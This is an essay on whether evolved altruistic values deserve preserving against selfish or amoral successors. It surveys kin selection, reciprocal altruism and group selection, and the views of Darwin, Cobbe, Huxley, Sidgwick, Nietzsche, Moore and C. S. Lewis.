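# Should evolved altruistic values be preserved if selfish or amoral values would replace them?

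## What the question asks, and how selfless motives can evolve

People often want others to do well, and not only because they expect something in return. They feel sympathy for a stranger in pain, they object to unfair dealing that doesn't harm them, and some give money to people they will never meet. *Inherited altruistic values* here means this concern for others, as biological and cultural evolution have shaped it in people alive today.

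Evolution continued after it produced these values. If people who care less about others leave more descendants or gather more power, later generations may care less too. Artificial minds that never cared about others might also come to hold most of the world's influence. A *successor* is whoever holds most influence after present humans, whether biological descendants, altered humans or artificial minds. It is selfish if it cares only about itself or its own line, and amoral if it has no moral concern at all. Since Charles Darwin's time, biologists and philosophers have disagreed about whether replacement by such a successor would be a loss and, if so, what people should do about it.

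In a hypothetical remote valley, almost everyone is kind. Households take in orphans, sit up with the sick and leave their own harvest to save a neighbour's. This leaves them less time and food for their own families, and a kind couple raises on average two children who go on to have children themselves. A few families help only their own, and such a couple raises 2.2. Children take after their parents, and nobody robs or kills anybody. If the indifferent families begin as one in a hundred, they make up half the valley after about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years, and 99 in a hundred after about 96 generations. The valley's eventual inhabitants are healthy and fairly content. They keep bargains when doing so benefits them, but they don't stop to help a stranger who has collapsed in the road.

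Many readers will feel that something has gone wrong here, but it is not obvious what. The stranger goes without help, a way of living that the founders admired has disappeared, and the founders' hopes for the valley have failed. These are separate complaints, since a good ambulance service staffed by people who work only for the wage would resolve only the first.

### Motives and the selection behind them

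Natural selection spreads a heritable trait because of its effects on reproduction, so the founders' kindness did not literally evolve "for its own sake", as someone defending it might say. But a motive need not aim at the effect that explains its spread. A hungry person wants food, usually without thinking of offspring. Similarly, a kind person may want a neighbour to recover and want nothing further from it, even if the tendency to have such wants spread because it once helped the ancestors of kind people reproduce.

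The word "altruism" has two meanings. *Evolutionary altruism* is behaviour that lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives sterile worker ants and bees as the extreme case. They leave no offspring and spend their lives caring for the queen's, presumably without any conscious intention. *Psychological altruism* is wanting another's good for its own sake. A mother who loves her child is a psychological altruist, but caring for the child usually raises her own reproductive success, so her care is not evolutionary altruism.

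To want something "as an end" is to want it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of a person who wants an espresso, believes that the best espresso is on Main Street, and so comes to want to go there. The second desire is instrumental, since it exists only because of the first desire and the belief. Such chains must start with desires that don't come from other desires, and these are called ultimate desires. Psychological egoists hold that every ultimate desire is self-interested, so a single ultimate desire for someone else's well-being would refute them.

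### How selection can favour helping

Evolutionary altruism is a biological puzzle. A monkey that gives an alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself, while a silent monkey hears the warning without taking that risk. Other things being equal, silent monkeys should leave more offspring until no callers remain.

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, found a way out by following the gene and not the animal. He imagined a gene G that tends to cause altruistic behaviour. G spreads if the behaviour adds to the gene pool a batch of genes in which G is commoner than it is in the pool at large, and this can happen when the beneficiaries are relatives, who have a raised chance of carrying G themselves. In its now usual form, Hamilton's rule is that selection favours the behaviour when

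rb > c

where c is the cost to the actor and b the benefit to the recipient, both in expected offspring, and r is their relatedness: the probability that the two carry copies of the same ancestral gene at a given place in the genome. Suppose that helping costs the actor one offspring and brings the recipient three. For a full sibling r is 1/2, so rb is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and selection favours helping. For a first cousin r is 1/8, rb is 0.375, and selection works against it; the cousin would have to gain more than eight. Hamilton (1964) drew the consequence that an organism in the world of his model would give its life for no single relative, but would do so to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins. How general the rule is remains a matter of dispute, and Birch, in *Relatedness and altruism*, takes up the suspicion that a formula so simple can be no more than a rule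 of thumb.

Kinship matters in this argument because it directs help towards other altruists, and anything else that does so will also work. The encyclopedia's entry on biological altruism illustrates this with organisms that meet once, in pairs. Two altruists leave 11 offspring each and two selfish organisms leave 5 each, while in a mixed pair the selfish one leaves 20 and the altruist none. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 offspring and selfish organisms 12.5. If altruists meet only altruists, they average 11 and selfish organisms average 5.

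The American biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping an unrelated partner can also benefit the helper if the partner is likely to return the favour. Suppose the payoffs are the same and one partner follows a strategy called Tit-for-Tat, helping at the first meeting and afterwards doing whatever the other did last time. A partner who never helps gets 20 at the first meeting and 5 at each later one, a total of 30 after three meetings, while a partner who always helps gets 33. For this to work, individuals must meet often and recognise each other, as vampire bats do when they share blood with companions that failed to feed.

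Trivers called this reciprocal altruism, but the philosopher Elliott Sober denies that it is evolutionary altruism. He is right under the definition above, since the helper gains more than it loses over its lifetime. The helper's motive may still be selfless, however. Alejandro Rosas defends the possibility that psychological altruism evolved as a biologically selfish trait, and draws on Darwin's and Trivers's accounts of the social emotions to connect the two. Someone who is fond of a friend may be a better partner, and gain more from the friendship, than someone who keeps track of favors.

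Selection between groups is the mechanism that bears most directly on the valley. The biologist David Sloan Wilson summarizes it in a line quoted by The Chronicle of Higher Education (2015): "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." In a simple example, two groups have 100 members each, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. Each member leaves 1 offspring plus the altruist share of its group, which gives 1.8 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, except that altruists leave 0.1 fewer. Offspring have the same trait as their parents.

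| | Altruists before | Altruists' offspring | Others' offspring | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinder group | 80% | 80 × 1.7 = 136 | 20 × 1.8 = 36 | 79.1% |
| Less kind group | 20% | 20 × 1.1 = 22 | 80 × 1.2 = 96 | 18.6% |
| Both groups, counted together | 50% | 158 | 132 | 54.5% |
| The same 200 in one merged group | 50% | 100 × 1.4 = 140 | 100 × 1.5 = 150 | 48.3% |

Altruists become a smaller share of each group, because their neighbours enjoy the same benefits without giving up the 0.1. They become a larger share of the whole population because most of them live in the group that grows by 72 per cent, while most non-altruists live in the group that grows by 18 per cent. If the groups merge before anyone reproduces, this advantage disappears. The merged population still leaves 290 offspring, and each altruist still gives up 0.1 and does the same total amount of good, but half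 of that good now goes to non-altruists, so altruism declines. Selection can therefore turn against an inherited motive that has not changed, and a new road into the valley might be enough to cause this by mixing the groups.

Sober and Wilson used a table of this kind in *Unto Others* (1998). Their numbers differ, with altruists falling from 20 to 18.4 per cent in one group and from 80 to 78.7 in the other, but rising from 50 to 51.6 overall. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, reprints the table and disputes what it shows. The calculation uses only the fitness of altruists and non-altruists in each setting, not the fitness of a group, and he would rather say that a gene for altruism has different effects in different social environments. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the process is called group selection, and many biologists add that the newer models of group selection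 are mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most cases, if not all.

A more serious limit is that altruists' gains can be temporary. Hamilton had already objected to an earlier model of this type that altruism must eventually fall to zero unless the groups break up and re-form in a way that brings altruists together again. The two groups above illustrate his point. If they stay apart, the overall share of altruists rises to about 69 per cent after seven or eight generations, because the more altruistic group outgrows the other. The share then falls towards zero as non-altruists multiply inside the more altruistic group. An increase over one generation is therefore poor evidence that altruists will last.

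### From helpful behaviour to real concern

The account so far doesn't explain why anyone would care about others, because selection acts on what organisms do, and an egoist with the right incentives can help a great deal. Sober and Wilson argued that real concern may still produce help more reliably. Suppose that parents who look after their children well leave more descendants. One kind of parent helps only because the child's distress is painful to watch and helping seems the way to stop the pain. This works only if the distress hurts every time and the parent always believes that helping, rather than leaving the room, will stop the pain. Another kind of parent wants the child to be well, and needs only to notice when it isn't. The second arrangement can fail in fewer ways, so selection could favour psychological altruism towards children.

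Schulz (2011) reports in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* that the philosopher Stephen Stich finds three of Sober and Wilson's four evolutionary arguments unconvincing from the start, and thinks the fourth neglects findings in cognitive science that leave egoistic explanations open. If evolution could have given parents an unshakeable belief that helping relieves their own pain, an egoistic parent might be as reliable as a loving one. Sober and Wilson's case is best read as showing that psychological altruism could evolve, without establishing that it did.

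Experiments provide some independent evidence of selfless motives. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had students watch another student, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks, and then asked them to take her place. Some could leave at once if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. The experimenters raised empathy in some students by letting them read that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own. If empathy merely makes another's pain unpleasant to watch, students who felt it should have left when they could, but they remained willing to help. An egoist can answer that they expected the memory of Elaine to trouble them after they left, so the result counts against the simplest form of egoism without settling the question. In a later version the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful, and even empathising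 students then helped less when they could easily leave, as egoism predicts, so concern for others can be real and still give way when helping would hurt more.

Concern for distant strangers is harder to explain, since they are neither kin nor likely to return the help. William FitzPatrick, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* (2025), considers a person who sends a cheque for children in Darfur. Early humans had little friendly contact with outsiders, so undiscriminating sympathy would mostly have benefited relatives and likely partners, and may have taken fewer resources than a more selective kind. That sympathy now extends to distant strangers, much as a taste for fat outlasted the scarcity that made it useful. FitzPatrick stresses that such histories are largely speculative, and that the donor's concern may owe more to moral reflection than to any adaptation.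 But if this history is even roughly right, selection no longer supports some of what people most admire in inherited altruism.

### Wanting a thing and its being worth having

People can want something as an end without its being worth having. Bishop Joseph Butler observed in the eighteenth century that revenge makes people want another person to be harmed, and they may want this without seeking any advantage for themselves. Selection could have produced that motive too. A case for preserving altruism therefore has to show that altruism is worth having, whether for its own sake (*final value*) or for what it brings about (*instrumental value*).

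The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the distinction with the question of why it is good to help people in need. One may answer that it is good for their needs to be met, and then that this is good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answers reach something that is good in itself, and the earlier things are good for its sake. How we judge the valley depends largely on where this chain stops. If it stops at people's welfare, kindness has only instrumental value, and a society that met everyone's needs without kindness would lack nothing important. If it stops at kindness itself, or at friendship and love, that society would be missing something however well it ran. *Consequentialism*, the view that acts, motives and institutions should be judged only by their outcomes, does not settle the matter alone, because a consequentialist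 may count the existence of kind people as a good outcome.

Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999) defines final value as the value a thing has as an end, and intrinsic value as value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. A grandmother's ring, for example, may be precious for its own sake because it was hers. Inherited altruism could likewise be worth keeping as an end, but partly because of whose it is and how people came by it.

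### Prediction, judgment and action

Three questions about the valley are easily confused. The first is whether altruism will be displaced, which models, history and experiments can help answer. The second is whether displacement would be bad. No model can show that, so anyone who regrets the fall to 48.3 per cent in the merged group needs an ethical reason. The third is whether anyone should prevent it. Even if the founders were certain that their kindness was doomed and that its end would be a disaster, they could still be wrong to limit the size of their neighbours' families by force. And people who think displacement unlikely may have good reason to take an easy precaution.

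In *Altruism*, a doctoral dissertation in anthropology, Caleiro (2021) asks whether altruism is sustainable over the long term, which long-run state would be desirable "from an altruistic perspective", and how to get there. These questions can be asked together as long as an answer to one isn't mistaken for an answer to another. A world without altruism will probably look bad from an altruistic perspective, but an indifferent successor will not share that perspective. Whether this matters depends on whether such a world is bad regardless of anyone's attitudes, or whether calling it bad expresses what present people care about. Whether altruism's evolutionary origin casts doubt on its claims is a separate dispute.

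"Preserving" altruism is also ambiguous, because a value can survive without staying in control, or stay in control when few people hold it. The kind families might survive as one village among a hundred, free to live as they please but with no say in how the country treats strangers. Alternatively, the founders could leave a well-funded hospital and a law that obliges everyone to help the injured, and indifferent descendants might maintain the hospital and obey the law for centuries because they would lose too much by doing otherwise. People who value kindness as an end have most reason to want the village, while those who value it for what it does for people in need should prefer the hospital and the law. The second group should also worry about what happens when the indifferent majority realizes it can abolish both.

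## Darwin, Huxley, Nietzsche and their critics, 1871 to 1903

In 1868 the essayist William Rathbone Greg complained that natural selection was failing in human beings. As Alison Stone summarises his view in *Frances Power Cobbe* (2022), the milder Europe's punishments became and the better Europeans cared for the weak, the further they moved from natural selection. Greg favoured an early form of eugenics. His readers had to decide whether sympathy was worth keeping if it hindered selection.

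In *The Descent of Man* (1871, second edition 1874), Darwin accepted much of Greg's biology but rejected his conclusion. Darwin's reasons depend partly on where he thought sympathy came from.

### Where sympathy came from, and what it costs

Darwin thought that social feeling probably grew out of the affection between parents and young. Adam Smith and, more recently, the psychologist Alexander Bain had explained sympathy by memory. On their view, seeing a hungry person revives the unpleasant feeling of our own past hunger, and we feed the person to relieve our discomfort. Darwin objected that any sufferer would then arouse the same sympathy, whereas people feel immeasurably more for someone they love than for someone they don't care about. He suggested that sympathy is directed from the start at known members of one's own community. Natural selection would then strengthen it, because communities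 with the most sympathetic members would flourish best and rear the most offspring.

Within a single tribe, however, a man who would die sooner than betray his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". Darwin therefore doubted that selection within a tribe could multiply such people, and he looked for other causes. He suggested that people learn that those who help usually receive help, and from this "low motive" may acquire a habit of helping, which strengthens sympathy. He thought praise and blame were a stronger influence, and that a man who gives his life for glory may do more for his tribe by his example than by leaving children who take after him. A tribe with many such people would also defeat most others, so competition between tribes could favour self-sacrifice even if competition within them did not. This is the basic idea of group selection.

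Darwin wrote that as tribes join into nations, people need only the simplest reasoning to see that they should extend their sympathy to fellow citizens they have never met. After that, he wrote, only "an artificial barrier" keeps them from extending it to the people of all nations. Kindness to animals comes last, and he thought it had spread through teaching, example and habit, owing little or nothing to the reproductive success of kind people.

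Darwin noted that civilised societies build asylums, relieve the poor and vaccinate, so that people with weak constitutions live to have children. Reasoning from the breeding of domestic animals, he thought that this "must be highly injurious to the race of man". The analogy is poor evidence, since breeders judge animals by their own purposes, and Darwin measured no actual harm. But he argued that people should go on helping even if the harm is real. He wrote that they could not suppress their sympathy, even if hard reasoning favoured it, without damaging "the noblest part of our nature". A surgeon may harden himself during an operation because he is acting for the patient's good, but deliberate neglect of the helpless would bring a "contingent benefit" together with "an overwhelming present evil". Darwin concluded that people must accept the harmful effects of helping.

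Darwin's passage combines several arguments. When he compares benefit and evil, he is arguing from consequences. If that is his whole argument, his conclusion holds only while the benefit of neglect stays uncertain or small. If someone proved that neglect would spare later generations a great deal of disease, the benefit could outweigh the evil. The surgeon example concerns character. The surgeon can harden himself without losing his sympathy because he is acting out of sympathy, while people who taught themselves to watch the helpless die would probably find it hard to stay hardened only in the cases they had chosen. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the passage, but it can still be an argument for protecting sympathy because of what hardened people would do. Only the word "noblest" suggests that sympathy has final value, so that its decay would be a loss even if nobody suffered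 from it, and Darwin gave no argument for that.

Darwin was confident that sympathy was noble, but his own standard of morality does not justify that confidence. He proposed to judge conduct by the "general good", which he defined as raising as many strong, healthy individuals as possible, "with all their faculties perfect". If asylums weaken the species, closing them would seem to serve the general good, unless sympathy is itself one of the faculties that ought to be perfect.

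Darwin saw "no cause to fear that the social instincts will grow weaker" in future generations, and thought inheritance might even fix virtuous habits in the species. Biologists have since abandoned the kind of inheritance this would require. Without it, his optimism rests on culture and on competition between tribes. In a valley with no neighbouring tribes, his doubts that selection within a tribe favours altruists are a reason to expect the social instincts to weaken.

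### Beings raised like hive bees

Darwin explained conscience by how long different instincts last. Hunger and anger are strong briefly and then hard even to recall, whereas the social instinct is always present. Someone who has harmed a neighbour in anger later compares the faded memory of that anger with the social instinct, which is still active, and feels remorse. Darwin's example was the swallow, which will desert its nestlings when the urge to migrate is strongest. Once the journey was over and the urge had passed, a swallow that could not stop picturing its young dying of cold and hunger would be in agony.

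On Darwin's account, any social animal would acquire a conscience if it became intelligent enough, but not necessarily a human one. Worker hive bees kill the drones, who are their brothers, and the queen kills her fertile daughters. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. A woman who spared her brother would presumably feel remorse, as the swallow would.

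Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish philosopher and campaigner for women and animals, replied in *Darwinism in Morals* (1871), which Stone reprints with notes. Cobbe did not dispute that humans descended from apes, but she objected that Darwin had made duty an accident, "the provincial prejudice" of one small world, at which better-informed beings on Mars might smile. She granted that duties vary with circumstances, so that there could be no duty to feed the hungry in a world where nobody needed food. She compared this with geometry, where a theorem about triangles is true everywhere, although someone must measure a particular field to learn whether the theorem applies to it. But she argued that Darwin's example of the bees requires more than a new application of the same principle. Worker bees killing the drones cannot be called "benevolence" in any sense of the word, so Darwin must mean that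 the principle itself could have been the reverse.

Cobbe also thought that Darwin had misdescribed remorse. Suppose one man accidentally causes a friend's death while trying to save him at sea, while another, out of jealousy, withholds the means of saving his friend, certain that nobody will find out. The first man will feel regret, but any sensible person would call it morbid if he blamed himself. The second may feel little regret but will feel remorse for the rest of his life. Cobbe asked how an inherited memory of what is useful could produce remorse as distinct from regret. Darwin has part of an answer, because only the second man acted against his social instinct. But Darwin does not explain why that man feels that he has broken a law, and not merely that he has lost a friend.

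In *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays* (1894), the biologist T. H. Huxley imagined a drone bee with a taste for moral philosophy. The drone would have to believe in intuitive duties, because worker bees toil for a bare living from the moment they leave their cells, before they can have calculated any advantage. The drone would be right that calculation does not explain their devotion, but the devotion is still an instinct. We would therefore expect a creature with strong social instincts to feel a sense of sacred obligation whether or not there is a moral law.

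Darwin replied to Cobbe that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, reviewing her, similarly argued that different actions promote the general happiness in different circumstances, and that this threatens nobody's morals. He added that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution to its population problem. Darwin doubted it, given how many human societies had killed infant girls. If the good of the community is the standard for both species, then bees and humans share a principle, and Cobbe's objection has little force. But Darwin's account of conscience doesn't supply that standard. His bees would feel the duty because the instinct lasts, even in a hive where killing drones no longer did any good.

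Darwin's bees matter to the question of replacement because they are not selfish. A successor like them might work itself to death for its community, yet have no tenderness for any individual and not feel that anything was missing. Cobbe could say that it was mistaken about right and wrong. Anyone who thinks that conscience depends on evolutionary history, a worry that Sharon Street put in its modern form in 2006, must either find some other standard or accept that the loss is a loss by human standards. The second option is not as weak as Cobbe supposed, because people can still care about something after learning that it came about by chance, as parents do when they learn that chance determined which children they had.

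Cobbe expected people to care less. She wrote that the theory's triumph would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Darwin hoped that few people held their belief in the permanence of virtue on "so weak a tenure". Her prediction is hard to test because she also thought that generations might pass before a philosophers' theory changed how most people behaved.

### Spencer's forecast and Sidgwick's test

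Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", thought in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that evolution would end the conflict between self-interest and concern for others. He took parents as his model. A mother usually gets pleasure from looking after her child, so what benefits the child also satisfies her, and he expected other relationships to develop the same way. He thought sympathy could grow only as fast as suffering declined, because a person who felt everyone's pain in a wretched society would find life unbearable. As peaceful industry reduced suffering, sympathy would bring more pleasure than pain, people would exercise it more, and their children would inherit a stronger capacity for it. Eventually there would be so little distress that people would compete for chances to help, and the highest altruism would be to leave some of those chances to others.

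The serious weakness in Spencer's account is that it explains how helping becomes pleasant but does not show that helpers will have more descendants. Even if the valley's kind households enjoyed every hour at a neighbour's bedside, they would still raise an average of two children, while the other families raised 2.2. Like Darwin, Spencer needed to assume that people strengthen a feeling by exercising it and that their children inherit the gain.

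Sidgwick attacked what people inferred from the forecast and largely left the forecast itself alone. *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876), which he wrote before *The Data of Ethics* but with Spencer's earlier books in mind, argues that every moral principle anyone has held, true or false, developed out of something that was not moral. The fact that a principle developed therefore cannot show whether it is true. Nor does it justify general scepticism. Someone who distrusts conscience because it evolved must also distrust every other faculty, including the ones they used to learn about evolution. The same distrust would extend to higher mathematics, which people grasped long after they had a moral sense.

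Sidgwick next considered the view that survival is itself the goal, which Darwin's "general good" came close to. On this view, he argued, two equally numerous species would be equally good, except that the older one would have a better claim because of its longer record of survival. Among human beings, high fertility would outweigh "the finest moral and intellectual endowments". He allowed that a society must exist before it can be good, and that for most of history survival was so difficult that morality could serve few other purposes. But he thought it unreasonable to stop at "the mere securing of existence", as he put it in *Methods of Ethics*, and not try to make that existence more desirable.

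Sidgwick's own test was the happiness of all sentient beings, present and future, with no preference for one's own. He believed that more complex creatures are generally happier, and he listed wider sympathy among the things that usually make them so, but he thought the link between complexity and happiness too unreliable to replace the test. Spencer measured progress by how closely an organism's responses match changes in its surroundings. Sidgwick pointed out that an invalid's body often responds with more discrimination than a healthy one but is no better at staying alive. Sidgwick's *Mr. Spencer's ethical system* (1880) argues that explaining how current moral ideas arose could not give authority to the truer morality Spencer expected to replace them, since Spencer himself regarded the current ideas as one-sided.

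If Sidgwick is right, only happiness matters in itself, and everyone's counts, including that of the stranger in the road. Neither the indifferent families' success in the valley nor the founders' admiration for their own way of life has any value by itself. Kindness is then valuable only as a means to happiness, and selfish successors who were happier and harmed nobody else would be an improvement. Whether or not one accepts this, Sidgwick's argument that we need a standard other than survival to judge what evolution produces is convincing. He had to defend happiness as that standard on other grounds.

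### Huxley's garden

Cobbe had thought that selection made people competitive and cruel, and that only a morality from outside nature could restrain them. Huxley, Darwin's most combative defender, did not believe in divine law, but he agreed that morality conflicts with natural selection. In his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he called the struggle for existence the "cosmic process" and said that ethical progress depends on combating it. He argued that the fittest are only those who suit present conditions, and that they might be lichens and microscopic algae if the northern hemisphere cooled. He also argued that people cannot learn goodness by following nature, since thieves and murderers follow it as much as philanthropists do.

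A year later Huxley added an introductory essay that compares an ethical society to a garden. A gardener walls off a patch of wild ground, clears it, and keeps the conditions there suited to the plants he prefers. Those plants would die outside, where only plants suited to the existing conditions survive. If the gardener leaves, the weeds return. Huxley thought that ethical societies similarly protect people who would lose an open struggle, and that the protection lasts only as long as somebody keeps up the work.

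Huxley insisted that human beings, with their intelligence and moral feelings, are as much products of the cosmic process as any weed, which raises the question of how the process can oppose itself. If that was absurd, he replied, "I am sorry for logic", because it happens. When a man pulls on both ends of a string, his arms work against each other, though both draw on the same body. The governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. These examples show that there is no contradiction, and they fit motives well, because selection can produce a wish for a neighbour's good, and the person who has the wish can then act on it in ways that selection doesn't reward.

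They also make Huxley's contrast less sharp. John Dewey objected in 1898 that the gardener uses one part of nature to change another, and that in a society which punishes theft and rewards help, the helpful are among the fit. Dewey was right that fitness depends on surroundings which people partly make. But those surroundings can still favour the wrong people, as they do in the valley. Huxley saw this danger too, and warned that if everyone inside the wall is safe and has children freely, the population will outgrow the food and the struggle will begin again.

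Huxley rejected breeding better citizens as a remedy. He argued that no ruler knows enough to pick them out in childhood, and that people who spent their lives weeding out the unfortunate would have little sympathy left to hold their society together. Darwin had also argued from the effect on character, but Huxley spelled out the consequence for society. Huxley did not recommend unlimited kindness, however. A gardener who treated slugs, weeds and trespassers as he would like to be treated in their place would soon have no garden, and a community that strictly obeyed the golden rule could survive only under the protection of others who did not.

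Huxley never gave a reason for taking the gardener's side, a preference that hardly needed defending before an audience in Victorian Oxford. He said openly that evolution can explain how good and bad tendencies arose, but not why we should prefer the good ones.

### Nietzsche on the value of selflessness

Six years earlier, the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche had demanded that defence. In the preface to *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he wrote that moralists had taken the worth of compassion and self-sacrifice for granted, and that it was time to examine "the value of these values". He asked whether the good man might be a symptom of decline, living comfortably in the present in a way that harmed the future.

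English writers had supposed that people first praised selfless acts because they were useful, and later forgot the reason. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche answered that nobles first used "good" to describe themselves, meaning strong, proud and high-born. The weak, who could not take revenge in action, took it by calling their masters' power evil and their own patience and humility good. This history is largely conjecture, but Nietzsche did not rest his case on it. In a part of *The Gay Science* published the same year, he remarked that even if a morality had grown out of an error, that would not touch the question of its value, a point on which he and Sidgwick agree.

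Nietzsche argued that a culture that treats suffering as the worst evil and selflessness as the highest virtue teaches people capable of great things to distrust what they need to achieve them, such as ambition, solitude and severity towards themselves. A young Goethe who accepted this might spend his life helping others instead of writing. In *The Antichrist* (1895) Nietzsche added that pity preserves what selection would have removed. Darwin had feared much the same but still called the feeling noble, so the two disagree more about what "noble" means than about the biology.

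None of this makes Nietzsche an ally of the indifferent families. He denied that the struggle for life favours his higher types. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), he wrote that the weak defeat them again and again because the weak are more numerous and cleverer. So, unlike others, he feared that altruistic values would win. He would not have admired the valley's healthy and fairly content inhabitants either, since they resemble the "last men" of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, small people who believe that they have invented happiness. He said that Spencer's reconciliation of egoism and altruism almost made him sick.

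A defender of altruism can resist either part of Nietzsche's charge. He offered striking portraits but very little evidence that compassion stunts gifted people, many of whom have lived on other people's generosity. Even if it does stunt some of them, he needed a reason why their achievements should outweigh the care of everyone else. His objection about method is the hardest to answer. Someone who defends sympathy by pointing out how much the unsympathetic neglect others has assumed that neglect is bad, which is what sympathy inclines people to think. But humans also inherit a taste for greatness, and Nietzsche could not judge independently of that taste any more than his opponents could judge independently of pity.

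### "More evolved" and "better"

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that evolution could not settle such disputes for either side. He held that "good" names a simple quality that nobody can define. He called identifying it with a natural property, such as being pleasant or more evolved, the naturalistic fallacy.

Moore's main example was Spencer, who argued that certain kinds of conduct, above all peaceful cooperation, appear late in evolution, then asserted that they had gained "ethical sanction". Moore replied that Spencer had shown only that they were more evolved and had left out the step from "more evolved" to "better". Darwin's theory doesn't provide that step, because "the fittest" means only "the fittest to survive". The theory would explain equally well how a cooling earth came to favour some species that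 we think infinitely lower than ourselves.

Elsewhere Spencer did argue that conduct which produces more life is better because life is pleasant on the whole. Moore found a gap in this argument too. Suppose a thousand people have lives worth one unit of pleasure each, and fifty people could instead have lives worth forty units each. The smaller population would have twice as much pleasure in total, so if pleasure is what counts, more life is not always better. The same reasoning applies to any successors whose main achievement is being more numerous.

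Moore's claim that goodness is indefinable has had many critics, but the argument against Spencer does not depend on it. The argument requires only that something can be more evolved without being better, as in the case of the cooling earth. Moore allowed that evolution may have been progress so far, but to know this one must first judge which of its results are good. He also allowed that understanding evolution may help people see which of their aims are attainable, and by what means.

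Moore's case against Spencer applies to both groups. Winning would not make the indifferent families better, and the founders' kindness is not worth keeping merely because it evolved. It may be worth keeping for another reason. At the end of *Principia Ethica*, Moore named personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty as by far the greatest goods we can imagine. He reached this view by asking whether each thing would be good if it existed quite alone, and he offered no proof because he thought none was possible. Most readers who apply this test to the valley will probably side with the founders. Someone who grew up among the indifferent families might apply it and find nothing missing, and Moore's case against Spencer does not settle which of them is right.

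## Inherited morality as wisdom, burden or starting point, 1943 to 1988

In Moore's test, people judge a way of life by the feelings they already have, but those feelings can change. If parents could ensure that their grandchildren would be content among the indifferent families, eventually nobody would miss what had been lost. In *The Abolition of Man* (1944), based on lectures from 1943, the literary scholar C. S. Lewis imagined rulers with this power and asked how they would decide what to do with it.

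### Choosing for successors without a standard

Lewis used the Chinese word *Tao* for the doctrine that some things deserve certain responses whether or not anyone gives them. He found this doctrine in Plato, Confucius, the Stoics, early Hinduism, Judaism and Christianity. For example, Lewis did not enjoy the company of small children, and he regarded this as a defect in himself, like being tone deaf. His position is a form of *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes.

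Lewis began with a reformer who wants to strip away tradition and keep only what is useful or natural. This reformer has to explain why a soldier should die for the community. The death will be useful to other people, but it doesn't follow from that fact alone that the soldier should die. The reformer may then appeal to an instinct to preserve the species. But instincts conflict, and ranking them requires a standard that isn't itself an instinct. Lewis also doubted that this instinct exists. People want to protect their children and grandchildren, but the wish fades as they think of more distant descendants. He concluded that a reformer who cares about posterity has taken that concern from the tradition, which also contains duties to parents and demands of justice that the reformer may want to drop.

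Lewis then supposed that some later generation gains complete control over its descendants through eugenics, conditioning before birth and a perfected psychology. He called the few people in charge the Conditioners. Plato and Locke had also made plans for shaping children, but they had little power to carry them out, and earlier teachers accepted the morality they taught. The Conditioners must choose what kind of conscience their successors will have. They can't consult their own sense of duty, because they are also deciding whether to reproduce it. "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge," Lewis wrote. Once they set aside every motive that rests on a justification, they have only their wants, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather. These natural causes would then shape all their descendants, even though the Conditioners had mastered human nature.

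Lewis granted that the Conditioners' subjects might be happy, but said they would be "artefacts" and no longer men. On this view, the contentment of the valley's later inhabitants would not make up for what they had lost. The novelist Ayn Rand, who defended selfishness as a virtue, wrote hostile notes beside these pages, some of which the website Lewisiana reproduces. She protested that Lewis equated being human with tradition and treated anyone who chose their own values as an artefact. Lewis had applied the word to people whose values others had chosen for them. But Rand had found a weak point, because Lewis gave little argument for his claim that a mind formed outside the tradition would lack what matters in a human being.

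### Using some inherited values to revise others

Lewis thought people could reject some inherited rules. He contrasted a theorist who wants to rebuild English for commercial convenience with a great poet who changes it out of love. He wrote that a legitimate moral reformer shows that a rule conflicts with one its defenders consider more fundamental. Opponents of slavery did this when they reminded Christian slaveholders of the golden rule.

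But elsewhere Lewis asked what right a reformer has to keep some parts of the tradition and reject others. If the rejected parts have no authority, he argued, neither do the rest. This cannot be right as a general rule, because traditional moralities contain contradictions, as Lewis admitted. When two rules conflict, people have to give one up, and doing so does not discredit the other.

The same holds for people who can alter their descendants. Suppose the valley's founders discover a treatment that would remove their grandchildren's taste for revenge. They can ask whether it would make their grandchildren kinder and fairer, and whether it would leave them unable to defend a victim. They would be judging one inherited motive by several others. Lewis's argument works only against people who set all their values aside at once, and having the power to change human nature doesn't force anyone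 to do that.

Even the Conditioners may be better off than Lewis thought. He assumed they would stop respecting duty once they understood how to produce it, but Sidgwick had pointed out that every belief has a causal history, including the true ones. Lewis also argued that Conditioners who felt benevolent would have no reason to encourage benevolence in others unless they judged it to be good. But someone who wants people not to suffer already has a reason, since kind people will relieve suffering in the future. An *antirealist*, who denies that moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, can be satisfied with that. Lewis could still reply that this reason lasts only as long as the benevolence does. If the Conditioners' sympathies faded, they would have no reason to regret the loss, whereas a realist could say they had made a mistake.

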